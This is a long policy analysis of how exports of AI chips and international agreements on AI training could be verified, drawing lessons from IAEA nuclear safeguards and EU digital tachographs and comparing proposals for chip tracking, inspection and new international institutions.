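Inspectors could own other parts of the system, though, such as a landmark server. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, mentions two more that could be added to existing data centres: tamper-detecting power meters, and monitors that measure how much data passes between chips. These would show that 2,000 chips were busy and exchanging data, but not what they were computing. They are probably unnecessary for checking exports to Malaysia. Their advantage between rivals is that neither side would have to trust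 a device built into the other's chips.

### Staff and money

The IAEA has around 300 inspectors and spends roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, plus voluntary contributions. For comparison, the Trump administration wants $450 million for the whole of BIS. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 on a little over 3,000 activities, an average of between four and five days each.

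Counting servers should take less time than measuring plutonium, so a chip inspector could probably make more visits than a nuclear inspector. But training would still limit how fast an inspectorate could grow. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and only 11 people completed it in the year to June 2025. The IAEA's equipment also wears out, and the agency expects that from the late 2020s replacing it will cost more than members have contributed in the past.

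The IAEA's systems work without failure in more than 99.9% of uses. That is good enough for 1,400 cameras, but the same standard applied to a million chips could still produce up to 1,000 failures in each round of checks. An ordinary data-centre network is also unlikely to be as reliable as equipment that the IAEA designed to run unattended. A chip system therefore needs a cheap way to distinguish technical faults, such as broken cables, from smuggling before anyone travels to inspect the site.

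### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s the IAEA mainly checked whether accounts of nuclear material added up. An IAEA paper from 1989 describes the goals as confirming promptly that a facility's records were correct. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha to check the declared reactor fuel.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. The earlier inspectors had checked the places Iraq told them about, as their job required, but they had no routine right to enter the buildings at Tuwaitha that had housed part of the programme. Avellar and Grunewald blame the failure to find it earlier partly on the agency's mechanical, facility-by-facility approach.

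The agency's members then changed the job. An IAEA brochure describes the new aim as "credible assurance" about undeclared material and activities as well as declared ones. Three changes mattered most:

- **Earlier notice of new plants.** States used to describe a new facility about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since the early 1990s the agency has asked them to do so as soon as they decide to build.
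- **Environmental samples.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces and look for traces of uranium or plutonium that should not be there.
- **The Additional Protocol of 1997.** States that accept it declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site.

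The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, almost three decades after the agency's board approved it, 144 states had brought it into force and 47 other states with safeguards agreements had not. This suggests that adding powers to a monitoring system after countries have joined is slow, even when everyone knows why the first version failed.

The IAEA also changed how it chooses where to look. For each state, analysts list the possible routes to a bomb and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five, or more than five. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive material get more checks. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version to 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell, so the method mostly redistributed effort.

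BIS could do something similar. A Chinese company that wants 10,000 advanced chips might buy them through small resellers, rent them abroad, bribe someone at a large data centre or wait for Huawei to make comparable ones. BIS could estimate how long each route would take and focus its audits on the quickest.

Chip monitoring has a direct equivalent of the Iraq problem. Even if all 2,000 registered chips in Johor respond to every check on time, BIS learns nothing about another 1,000 unregistered chips in the next hall, or in Shanghai. Location checks, audits and random returns all start from a list of registered chips, so a good result shows only that the list is accurate.

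But undeclared chips would be much easier to prevent than undeclared uranium. Unlike Iraq, which could produce its own nuclear material, smugglers can't make advanced chips such as the H100. Almost all such chips come from a few factories, so a registry that starts there would leave very few undeclared at the outset. This wouldn't help with chips made in China, or with the large number already sold without a registry.

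### When a state refuses

Iran has tested nearly every stage of the process. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It stopped honouring those commitments in February 2021 but let the extra equipment keep running, with the data stored under seal in Iran (IAEA, 2022). The agency would get the data if Iran returned to the deal.

That June, an incident at the Karaj centrifuge workshop damaged some of the equipment, and data were lost. Iran blamed Israeli sabotage. Replacement cameras were not installed until December, and the IAEA could not rule out production at the workshop in the meantime.

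In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the extra equipment. Inspectors took down the cameras themselves and stored them with their data under IAEA seal, according to Murphy (2022). The removal covered 27 cameras. Around 40 others, which came under the treaty-based safeguards agreement, stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Because the extra monitoring was voluntary, Iran could end it with a short letter.

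The treaty did not protect inspectors' access for long. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined on 22 June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), a June report, shows that the agency had recently inspected the Bushehr power plant but none of the other declared sites. The agency estimates that Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 441 kg enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A year later it could not say how much was left or where it was. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites.

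The IAEA cannot fine a state or enter a site by force. Its board can report a breach to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. The agency can also look for evidence without entering a site. In February 2026 it used commercial satellite images to spot regular traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It asked to inspect, but Iran did not agree.

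BIS is in a stronger position in one respect, because it can stop future sales. Enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely, but AI chips are out of date within a few years. An operator in Johor that wants the next generation of chips therefore has a reason to keep responding to BIS, though that reason is weaker for a Chinese buyer with a domestic supplier.

Iran's experience is also a reason not to leave all the evidence in the host country. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur kept the detailed timing records, Malaysia could lose them or withhold them in a dispute. Sending BIS each pass or fail result on the day of the test would at least show when the problem began.

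### A sealed recorder in every lorry

European law limits lorry drivers to nine hours of driving on most days. Drivers used to record their hours on paper discs, which were easy to falsify. Since May 2006, new lorries and coaches covered by the rules have needed a digital tachograph. A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a recorder in the cab, and each driver inserts a personal smart card.

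The keys form a hierarchy with three levels:

1. **The root authority.** The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, a scientific service with a large site at Ispra in Italy, holds the root key. It uses this key to sign certificates for national authorities.
2. **National authorities.** Each country signs certificates for the recorders and cards made or issued under its responsibility.
3. **Recorders and cards.** Each has its own key and a certificate that leads back to Ispra.

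When a French inspector stops a Polish lorry, the inspector's card and the lorry's recorder check each other's certificates by following the chain to the root. The recorder then releases its data, without the inspector having to contact the Polish authorities. National authorities need new certificates from the root about every two years, and the Joint Research Centre can refuse to issue them to an authority that breaks the security rules. A refusal would eventually stop that authority from certifying new equipment, but lorries already on the road would keep running.

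Nvidia is in effect the root authority for its own chips. A public body could instead sign the certificates of Nvidia, AMD and other makers, and withdraw its approval from any maker that handled its keys carelessly. This would be much less work than signing every firmware update or licence, and it would not require governments to share keys in the elaborate way that a FlexHEG might.

Second-generation tachographs also have a plan for replacing the root key. The Joint Research Centre is supposed to change it every 17 years, and a certificate signed with the old key lets existing equipment trust the new one. AI chips will not last that long, but a licensing system for them should include a similar plan.

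### Workshops and roadside checks

Private workshops install the recorders, set them up and inspect them at least every two years. A mechanic needs a special smart card with a PIN to do this. The card and the recorder each hold half of a secret key, and the recorder can accept a new gearbox sensor only when the two halves are combined, so a driver can't simply fit his own.

A dishonest mechanic can tamper with a tachograph, and workshops depend on hauliers for business much as an accredited auditor would depend on chip owners. EU law requires national authorities to audit each workshop at least every two years and to carry out unannounced technical checks on at least 10% of them each year. The authorities must also guard against conflicts of interest, such as when a haulage company owns the workshop. A similar 10% rule for chip auditors would mean 84 repeat visits a year for every million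 chips.

Police and transport inspectors do the rest. EU countries must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, partly at the roadside and partly at company offices. For a driver who works 220 days a year:

220 × 3% = 6.6 days checked a year

Inspectors can check several of those days in one stop because the recorder and card hold weeks of data. Even so, the rate is well above that for exports to China and Hong Kong, of which BIS verifies less than 1%.

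Newer tachographs can also send a short signal to a roadside inspector while the lorry is moving. It reports events such as a sensor fault, a break in the power supply or an attempt to breach security. The law forbids automatic fines based on this signal, so the inspector uses it only to choose which lorry to stop. A late reply from a chip should carry about the same weight, helping inspectors decide what to check but not triggering a penalty by itself.

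### Fraud and redesign

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many lorries carry a manipulated tachograph. Police usually take a tachograph apart only when something already looks wrong, so illegal devices are far more common in the lorries they check this way than in all lorries on the road. Official counts of offences are too low because they leave out whatever inspectors missed. Chip smuggling figures have both problems.

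The device's history is better evidence that fraud was common enough to matter. The best-known trick was to put a magnet on the gearbox sensor, so that the tachograph recorded a rest while the lorry was doing 80 km/h. This worked without breaking the encryption, because the reading was already false when the sensor encrypted it. From October 2012, new recorders had to compare the gearbox signal with a second, independent source of motion data.

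The "smart" tachograph of 2019 was a bigger change, adding satellite positioning, the roadside signal and stronger cryptography. A second version, compulsory in new lorries since August 2023, records border crossings automatically and can check that satellite signals are genuine. But Europe's service for authenticating those signals was not ready in time, so the Commission had to allow a transitional model without it.

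Cheats are likely to treat chips the same way. Extracting a private key from an H100 is hard, so a smuggler would first look for a weaker target, such as the clock on the landmark server, the workshop that repairs the servers, or the employee who enters addresses in the registry. A Beijing company that rents chips through a Singaporean front is much like a driver who borrows a colleague's card, because both gain access through a genuine account or card that belongs to someone else.

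The redesigns were slow. The EU passed the law for digital tachographs in 1998, eight years before they became compulsory. The first generation used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which NIST stopped accepting for new digital signatures after 2013, but new lorries still came with first-generation tachographs until June 2019. Owners of older lorries that cross borders had to replace their tachographs in 2024 and 2025. Lorries that stay in their home country could mostly keep the old ones.

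### Beyond the European Union

Lorries from outside the EU also drive on EU roads, so the AETR, a United Nations agreement on drivers' hours in international road transport, extends the digital tachograph to non-EU countries, including Turkey, Serbia, Ukraine and Russia, which have had to use it since 2010. Under an arrangement between the European Commission and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, these countries use the root authority at Ispra rather than creating a second one.

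This precedent is encouraging because it puts Russian and Ukrainian recorders under a key held by the EU, but it also has limits. Countries outside the EU complained that they had too little say over technical changes made in Brussels, and the AETR's members spent years arguing about how to adopt the smart tachograph. Russia accepted the foreign root key for lorries that cross its borders, but for much of its domestic transport it requires a separate tachograph with cryptography that its own security service has certified.

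China might well make the same distinction. It could tolerate a foreign certificate on chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia but refuse one on chips in its own data centres.

### How closely chips resemble either system

| | Nuclear safeguards | Digital tachograph | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | About 1,400 cameras and 24,000 seals | Millions | Millions |
| Pace of redesign | Over five years for the latest camera system | Major versions in 2006, 2019 and 2023 | A new generation or major upgrade about once a year |
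| Rivalry between members | Often severe | Low inside the EU, higher in the AETR | Low to moderate with host states, severe with China |
| Value of cheating | Material for a nuclear weapon | More hours of driving from each driver | About $400,000 for a server with eight chips, or a large secret cluster |

The camera figure comes from a 2014 conference abstract, *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*. The server price is based on $50,000 per chip, as implied by Aarne and Grunewald's audit estimate.

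AI chips are both numerous and lucrative to divert. There are too many for the IAEA's methods alone. The 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024 and 2025 would outnumber the agency's seals by about 19 to one. The tachograph shows that certificates and routine checks can cover millions of devices, but a haulier who cheats gains only a few hours of driving. Someone who diverts 25 servers gets equipment worth about $10 million and can spend much of that on defeating the controls.

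The pace of chip redesign may be less of a problem than it seems. Both older systems used a complete device whose design stayed the same for years, and a chip maker could likewise keep its security block unchanged while redesigning the rest of the chip.

The tachograph is the better model for exports to friendly or neutral countries, though it would need stronger security and more inspections of the riskiest owners. The nuclear system is closer to what the United States and China would need to monitor each other. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, rivals would probably require joint audits of the hardware and software to show that neither contains a back door. The brief also reports that expert estimates for the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

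### Which tasks needed a new body

| Task | Nuclear safeguards | Digital tachograph |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | States by treaty, and the IAEA's board | EU institutions and the AETR's members |
| Certifying designs | The IAEA, with outside assessors | Existing national authorities, with compatibility tests at the Joint Research Centre |
| Holding keys | Mainly the IAEA | A new root authority inside the Joint Research Centre, and national authorities |
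| Keeping a registry | National and regional authorities, which report to the IAEA | National card issuers, linked by a shared network |
| Running remote checks | The IAEA | Police and transport inspectors |
| Inspecting sites | The IAEA | Police, transport inspectors and private workshops |
| Enforcing | The IAEA's board and the Security Council | National authorities and courts |
| Hearing appeals | Talks with the board, and arbitration for some disputes | National courts |

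Nuclear safeguards needed a new international body, the IAEA, for the work that rivals would not trust one another to do, chiefly reading the data and visiting the sites. States still kept their own accounts of nuclear material, and by June 2025, 127 of them were using a secure IAEA website to submit reports and other documents. Malaysia could similarly keep its own chip records and report to BIS.

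The tachograph needed much less, because existing police forces, courts, garages and certification bodies did most of the work. The main new institution was an office inside a laboratory. This was enough for EU countries because they already accepted one another's paperwork and had a common court for disputes. Turkey and Russia had neither advantage, but taking part required less trust because the root key gave the Commission no way to stop their lorries. A shared authority for chips would require similar trust if it only certified their identity, and far more if it also signed operating licences.

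## Would an agreement between rival states need a new international body?

When BIS checks whether a chip is still in Johor, only BIS needs to trust the result, and it can refuse the next export licence if it doesn't. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to convince the other that it was complying, and neither could count on punishing a violation by cutting off the other's chip supply.

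Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed that nobody in either country would train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations unless it had passed certain safety tests. China would have little reason to accept a certificate from BIS, which is part of the American government, or from Nvidia, which put the keys in its chips and has to obey American orders. The United States would have just as little reason to accept one from Huawei. Outside experts could not settle the matter by examining the chips, because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it (Harack, Trager et al., 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

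Sending inspectors creates a different problem, because someone who could see everything a data centre was computing could also steal its models or learn about intelligence and military work. In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between openness and security as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

### What each side would have to show

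An agreement between rival states depends on verifying how many AI chips each side has, what it has trained on them, and whether the training followed the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides this work according to what a state has declared.

A verifier has to confirm that the developer made each declared model the way it says it did, and that the model has the required properties. It also has to check for undeclared work by confirming that known data centres have no unexplained spare capacity and that there are no hidden data centres. Checking for undeclared work is harder, as the IAEA found in Iraq.

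Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which would leave universities and most companies alone. They describe six "layers" of evidence:

- security features inside the chips;
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
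- ordinary intelligence work.

Once fully built, each layer should be able to expose a violation by itself. Having different kinds of layers helps because an engineer could still report a violation even if a chip had a secret weakness.

Power meters are a good example of how the layers could support each other. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s uses far more electricity than its declared work would need, and the gap is equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 60 days. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could have performed:

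4,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is close to the EU AI Act's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The meter could not show what the chips had been used for, but inspectors would know which questions to ask.

### How to check a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues want developers to be able to prove what their chips did without showing anyone the model. The method uses cryptographic commitments, which are short digital fingerprints that fix a set of data without revealing it. Anyone who later receives the data can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that nothing has changed. With network devices, a check on a Chinese developer would go roughly like this:

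1. Inspectors from both countries examine the data centre and confirm that traffic between its main machines passes only through devices both sides trust.
2. While the chips work, the devices fingerprint the traffic, and both governments receive the fingerprints.
3. The developer later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the two countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints, then run the American tests on them.
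5. Both governments learn the results, and the neutral data centre deletes the data.

The American tests stay secret too, so the developer can't train its model to pass them.

A second version would replace the network devices with confidential computing, a feature of chips such as the H100 that keeps data hidden from others while the chip processes it. This version could start sooner because the feature already exists, but it again requires trusting the chip maker. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that confidential computing would keep data secret from every state. Harack and colleagues suggest running both versions in parallel, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

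Even a perfect version would have limits. Someone has to turn every rule into a test that a computer can run, which is much easier for "fewer than 10<sup>27</sup> operations" than for "safe". A model that uses the internet while running could also send or receive information that the check doesn't cover.

Armed forces would object most strongly to inspections, because an inspected data centre has a known location. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing military chips in an ordinary shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container, then its owner would drive it to a secret location while sensors continued to report that nobody had opened it. The sensors might reveal the location, because a rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and see exactly when each container registered it. Better shielding and less precise sensors might help, but Harack and colleagues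 call the idea highly speculative.

### How much of an institution the proposals need

The neutral data centre is already a small international institution, because someone has to pay for it, guard it, choose its staff and decide what happens when a test gives an unclear result. Harack and colleagues would allow several such centres in different countries, so that a state could ask for a second opinion.

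Aarne and Petrie's proposal needs a larger body because it puts a FlexHEG on new AI chips. This "body or forum" would choose the standard design, oversee the factories and decide which chips are powerful enough to be covered. It would also keep registries of chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines inside those factories. Inspectors would make random visits to all of these to look for violations such as tampering or unregistered production lines. National intelligence agencies would look for secret sites and pass on what they found, as they have done for nuclear inspectors.

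Member states would still handle most punishment. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips only report, and a state that breaks the rules or stops reporting faces retaliation from the others. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work.

The most far-reaching proposal is the "Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a set limit. They suggest 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a possible starting point, with an expert panel to revise the figure. Chips would stop at a built-in cap or when their licence ran out, and governments could limit chip production.

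Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the technical measures in eight such proposals but deliberately do not address who would run them. They find that the proposals focus mostly on controlling chips that inspectors already know about, and less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones.

| Proposal | Members | Body and powers | Main mechanisms | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
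| Aarne and Petrie | Ideally every state that can make AI chips | A new body or forum that sets the standard, oversees factories, keeps registries and inspects | FlexHEG, inspections, intelligence | A basic version fairly quickly, strong assurance much later |
| Baker and colleagues | States, including rivals | Jointly vetted devices, with several parties approving any enforcement | Six layers of evidence | Staff-based layers soon, devices after more research |
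| Harack and colleagues | Two or more states | A neutral data centre that members build and guard together | Network devices or confidential computing, plus inspection | Perhaps months for devices, a few years for the system |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Parties to any agreement that controls AI hardware | Left to later research | Monitored sites, chip tracking, searches for hidden sites | No single estimate |
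| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Global | Worldwide caps, licences and production limits, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties | Built-in caps, offline licensing, a chip registry | Urgent: they cite a forecast of danger as early as 2027–28 |

### The mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms and matched them with the situations in which governments might use them. A country regulating its own companies can mostly rely on existing tools, such as cloud providers' billing records and their power to suspend a customer. A treaty with many members would need metering inside chips, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches and proof of training, all of which still need research. Ansari described a requirement for several governments to sign before a large training run could begin as "speculative".

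Proof of training, a method for checking how a model was trained, is still far from ready. During training, a developer would save copies of the unfinished model at intervals, along with a record of the data it used. A checker would pick one interval, repeat the training from the copy saved at its start, and see whether the result matched the copy saved at its end. Existing versions are not provably secure, and nobody has a system that works at the scale of the largest training runs.

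Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Counting from April 2026, that means 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. Ansari also estimates that chipmaking could stop being concentrated in a few companies between about 2032 and 2036. On the pessimistic dates, chips with these mechanisms would be ready just as governments lost the power to require them.

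Harack and colleagues are more optimistic because they rely on devices outside the chip. These can be made with older, simpler methods, and both sides could watch the factory make them. Harack and colleagues say focused work might produce such devices in as little as several months. That estimate is too optimistic to base a treaty on, but the devices could at least monitor both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

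Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around both on-chip and external devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. They must develop a tap, for example, and work out whether the data it intercepts match the declared work and nothing else. A few years therefore seems more realistic than a few months, and Harack and colleagues themselves allow about five years of serious effort for rules on what data centres compute.

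Until then, an agreement could cover less. Physical inspection is possible now, so the two countries could declare their large data centres, let inspectors count the servers and compare electricity bills with the declared equipment. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though an employee would need a safe way to contact the other side's inspectors that the law doesn't treat as spying. Intelligence agencies already look for large sites. These methods could support a limit on how many chips each side has in one place, but they would be poor evidence about which model those chips had trained.

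### Chips that are already out there

When any agreement began, millions of chips would already be in use, most of them without the features it called for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and the data do not identify their owners. Better records would probably account for many of the untraced chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million to remain untraced.

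Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, either. Epoch AI has located the sites of about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

The best clue to a hidden data centre is its cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In a test, one program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

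Whether this matters depends on the limit in the treaty. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup>, 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The time to reach each limit, if the H100s run at 40% of their top speed, is:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × 989 trillion × 0.4)

| Hidden site | Chance of spotting it from outside | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
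|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Very low | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Low | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Good, unless someone disguises it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | High, and hard to disguise | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A limit of 10<sup>27</sup> looks enforceable, since anyone breaking it would need a huge site or a very long time. At 10<sup>24</sup>, inspectors would have to find sites that look like supermarkets. But the limit would probably have to fall as training became more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten also accept that a state trying hard to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000.

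Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chip makers' sales records and any government registries. Owners would send some chips back for new security hardware and register the rest, and inspectors would visit at random to check that nobody had assembled chips into a secret cluster. Gaming chips could probably stay exempt, because anyone who bought enough to matter would be conspicuous.

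The draft treaty with the strictest limit in the comparison, by Aaron Scher and others, would put every AI chip in a monitored facility. Inspectors could have chips switched off if they could not tell what the chips were doing. This would be very effective, but a company that had just spent billions of dollars on its own data centres would be very hard to persuade.

A government might also report that some of its chips had been lost or destroyed. If 1% of a million chips went missing, those 10,000 chips could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month. Offline licensing could not stop missing chips from running if they had never been modified to require a license. For those chips, the agreement could require proof of destruction and treat unexplained losses above a small allowance as a violation.

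Once inspectors tracked new chips from the factory, the problem of hidden chips would ease a little over time as those chips wore out or became outdated.

### Four forms the institution could take

Two rival states could settle disputes through a joint commission, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles. They signed it in December 1987, and inspectors were at work the following July. Each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, which is a good precedent for placing Chinese inspectors at, for example, a data centre in Texas.

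A commission like this would need no other country's agreement, and few people would see its secrets. It could also run the neutral data centre. But it would cover only two countries, so an American or Chinese company might move a forbidden training run to a third. It would also have no way to outvote a party that blocks an inspection. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019 on six months' notice, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

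Rival states could avoid creating a new body by expanding the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has trained inspectors and long experience of working in hostile countries. But its statute is about atomic energy, and changing the statute requires a two-thirds vote of its members and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of them. In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the agency's board, but a quarter of a century later too few had accepted it for it to take effect. Adding AI would be far more controversial, and a dispute about data centres might spread to nuclear inspections.

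*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for a new multilateral body with a role in AI roughly like the IAEA's in nuclear technology. The paper focuses mainly on countries with little computing power of their own. It cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud sites with AI chips, so a deal between the two leading countries would leave most of the world with rules it had no part in writing.

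The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what a new agency can achieve and how long it takes to set up. Governments negotiated for more than a decade before they opened the treaty for signature in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the agency's executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours. This is a much better rule than letting the accused country refuse. However, no member has ever demanded such an inspection, probably because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

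In a system of linked national institutes, each country could inspect its own companies to a common standard while the others reviewed its work. The Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, operates this way without a treaty, and both the United States and China belong to it. Ansari mentions it as a model for overseeing computing. Ten governments founded a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but China was not one of them.

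This form would be the quickest to set up and would keep most secrets within each country. It suits countries such as Malaysia or Germany. It is weak between rivals because foreign reviewers would mostly see what the national institute chose to show them.

| Form | Speed | Access | Secrecy | Voting | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country commission | Fast once leaders agree | Each side visits the other | Two governments see the results | Both must agree | A few months' notice, and the other side stops too |
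| Expanded IAEA | Slow, since it needs a new mandate | Experienced inspectors, but no experts in AI chips | Existing rules, staff from many countries | Board of 35, usually by majority | A dispute could damage nuclear inspections |
| New agency | Probably a decade | Widest, with surprise visits if members accept them | Hardest to protect | Major powers would want vetoes | 90 days' notice under the chemical weapons treaty |
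| Linked institutes | Fastest | Each country inspects itself | Most data stay at home | Consensus, with little binding force | A member can simply stop cooperating |

For a first agreement between the United States and China, the two-country commission seems the best option. It would be a new body, but it could start with a few hundred people and one data centre. National institutes in other countries could check that nobody moved the work there, and a wider agency could come later if the methods proved reliable.

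Ansari also expects governments to build these layers in order, from national rules to bilateral deals to a treaty, and says nuclear governance developed this way. But the IAEA opened in 1957, and governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, four years before the first American–Soviet limits on missiles. So governments would not have to wait for a bilateral deal on AI if a broader one became possible sooner.

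### What the United Nations and China have proposed

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises research on AI's benefits and risks. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

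Neither body can inspect anything, and their mandate excludes military uses. The panel could still help a future agreement by giving governments a shared account of the risks or advising them on where to set a training limit, but it would be poorly suited to settling an accusation of cheating.

China proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Premier Li Qiang presented it as a way to share AI's benefits, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate rules. The announcement did not cover inspectors or access to data centres. If the organisation took on such work, American officials would probably distrust a verification office in Shanghai, and Chinese officials would have the same objection to one in Washington.

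An international body might be better suited to a more modest job, such as receiving notices of large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would confirm that the notice existed before granting access. This needs no new hardware, and the Board considers it technically feasible. It would give honest countries a common list of large training runs, though it would not catch a government that owned chips and wanted to hide a project.

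### Would rivals join, and would they stay?

The obvious objection is that no government is ready to accept any of this. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume the political will exists, and Harack and colleagues concede that without it AI computations will remain largely unverifiable. Baker and colleagues point out that a crisis can change what governments will accept, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but governments are unlikely to have time during a crisis to develop verification tools such as network taps.

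A related objection is that each side would gain too much by cheating. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of a race between two powers. They conclude that both powers could prefer to stay in an agreement if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as today's balance of power, cheating first gives at most a 75% chance of winning, and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

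To see how this works, give today's balance a value of 100, winning 150, losing 0 and a catastrophe −100. The last two values are only illustrations. A state that breaks the agreement can then expect:

0.9 × (0.75 × 150 + 0.25 × 0) + 0.1 × (−100) ≈ 91

That is less than 100, so the state should stay in the agreement. But if it values winning at 200, the result is 125 and cheating is the better choice. The risk of catastrophe would then have to be above 20% for staying to be better. The model shows that an agreement could hold, but this depends heavily on how much leaders value winning and how seriously they take the danger, and nobody can measure either very well.

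The design of the agreement can reduce the reward for cheating. If chips only report, a country that catches its rival cheating can resume its own work the same day. If chips enforce the rules, an honest country might remain restricted while a rival that had secretly bypassed the controls pulled ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the reporting version would probably be more stable, even though it sounds weaker.

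Some preparation makes sense before governments are ready to negotiate. They can pay for prototypes of network taps, invite experts to try to break them, and start recording where new chips go. Harack and colleagues also suggest building AI data centres away from secret military equipment, which would cost little. Otherwise, a government may refuse the first request for an inspection because the inspectors would pass that equipment on their way in.

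## What would protect chip owners from error and abuse?

A government that joins a verification agreement can bargain over who holds the keys and who reads the data, but the company with 2,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, would have to accept whatever BIS and Nvidia had arranged, including any mistakes. Four harms could follow, and they are worse if the chip needs a licence to run than if it only reports its location.

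| Harm | With a location check | With offline licensing |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A letter, and perhaps a visit | The chip slows down or stops |
| Leaked business data | How many chips a site has, and who owns them | The same, and possibly how busy they are |
| Use for a purpose nobody approved | Officials ask the software for more information | Officials attach new conditions to each renewal |
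| A government or thief disables the chip | The check alone cannot do this | The design makes it possible |

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a million chips each answer one check a day, and 0.01% of the checks fail for reasons that have nothing to do with smuggling. The rate is only an illustration:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 false alarms a day

That is 36,500 a year, against the 1,500 or so end-use checks that BIS now manages.

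Repeating the failed checks helps a lot, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each failure were pure chance, a second check an hour later would leave one false alarm every 100 days. But a broken cable is usually still broken an hour later. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 failures clear up within the hour, and another eight within a week:

| When BIS acts | False alarms a day | False alarms a year |
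|---|---|---|
| After the first failure | 100 | 36,500 |
| After a second failure an hour later | 10 | 3,650 |
| After a week of failures | 2 | 730 |

Even 730 would take up half of BIS's present capacity, so someone else has to investigate first. The operator in Johor can inspect the server in person, and Nvidia can check whether its landmark is also failing to reach other chips. BIS or an auditor would visit only if neither could explain the problem. Investigators should also group failures by site, because one faulty network switch could disconnect all 2,000 chips at once.

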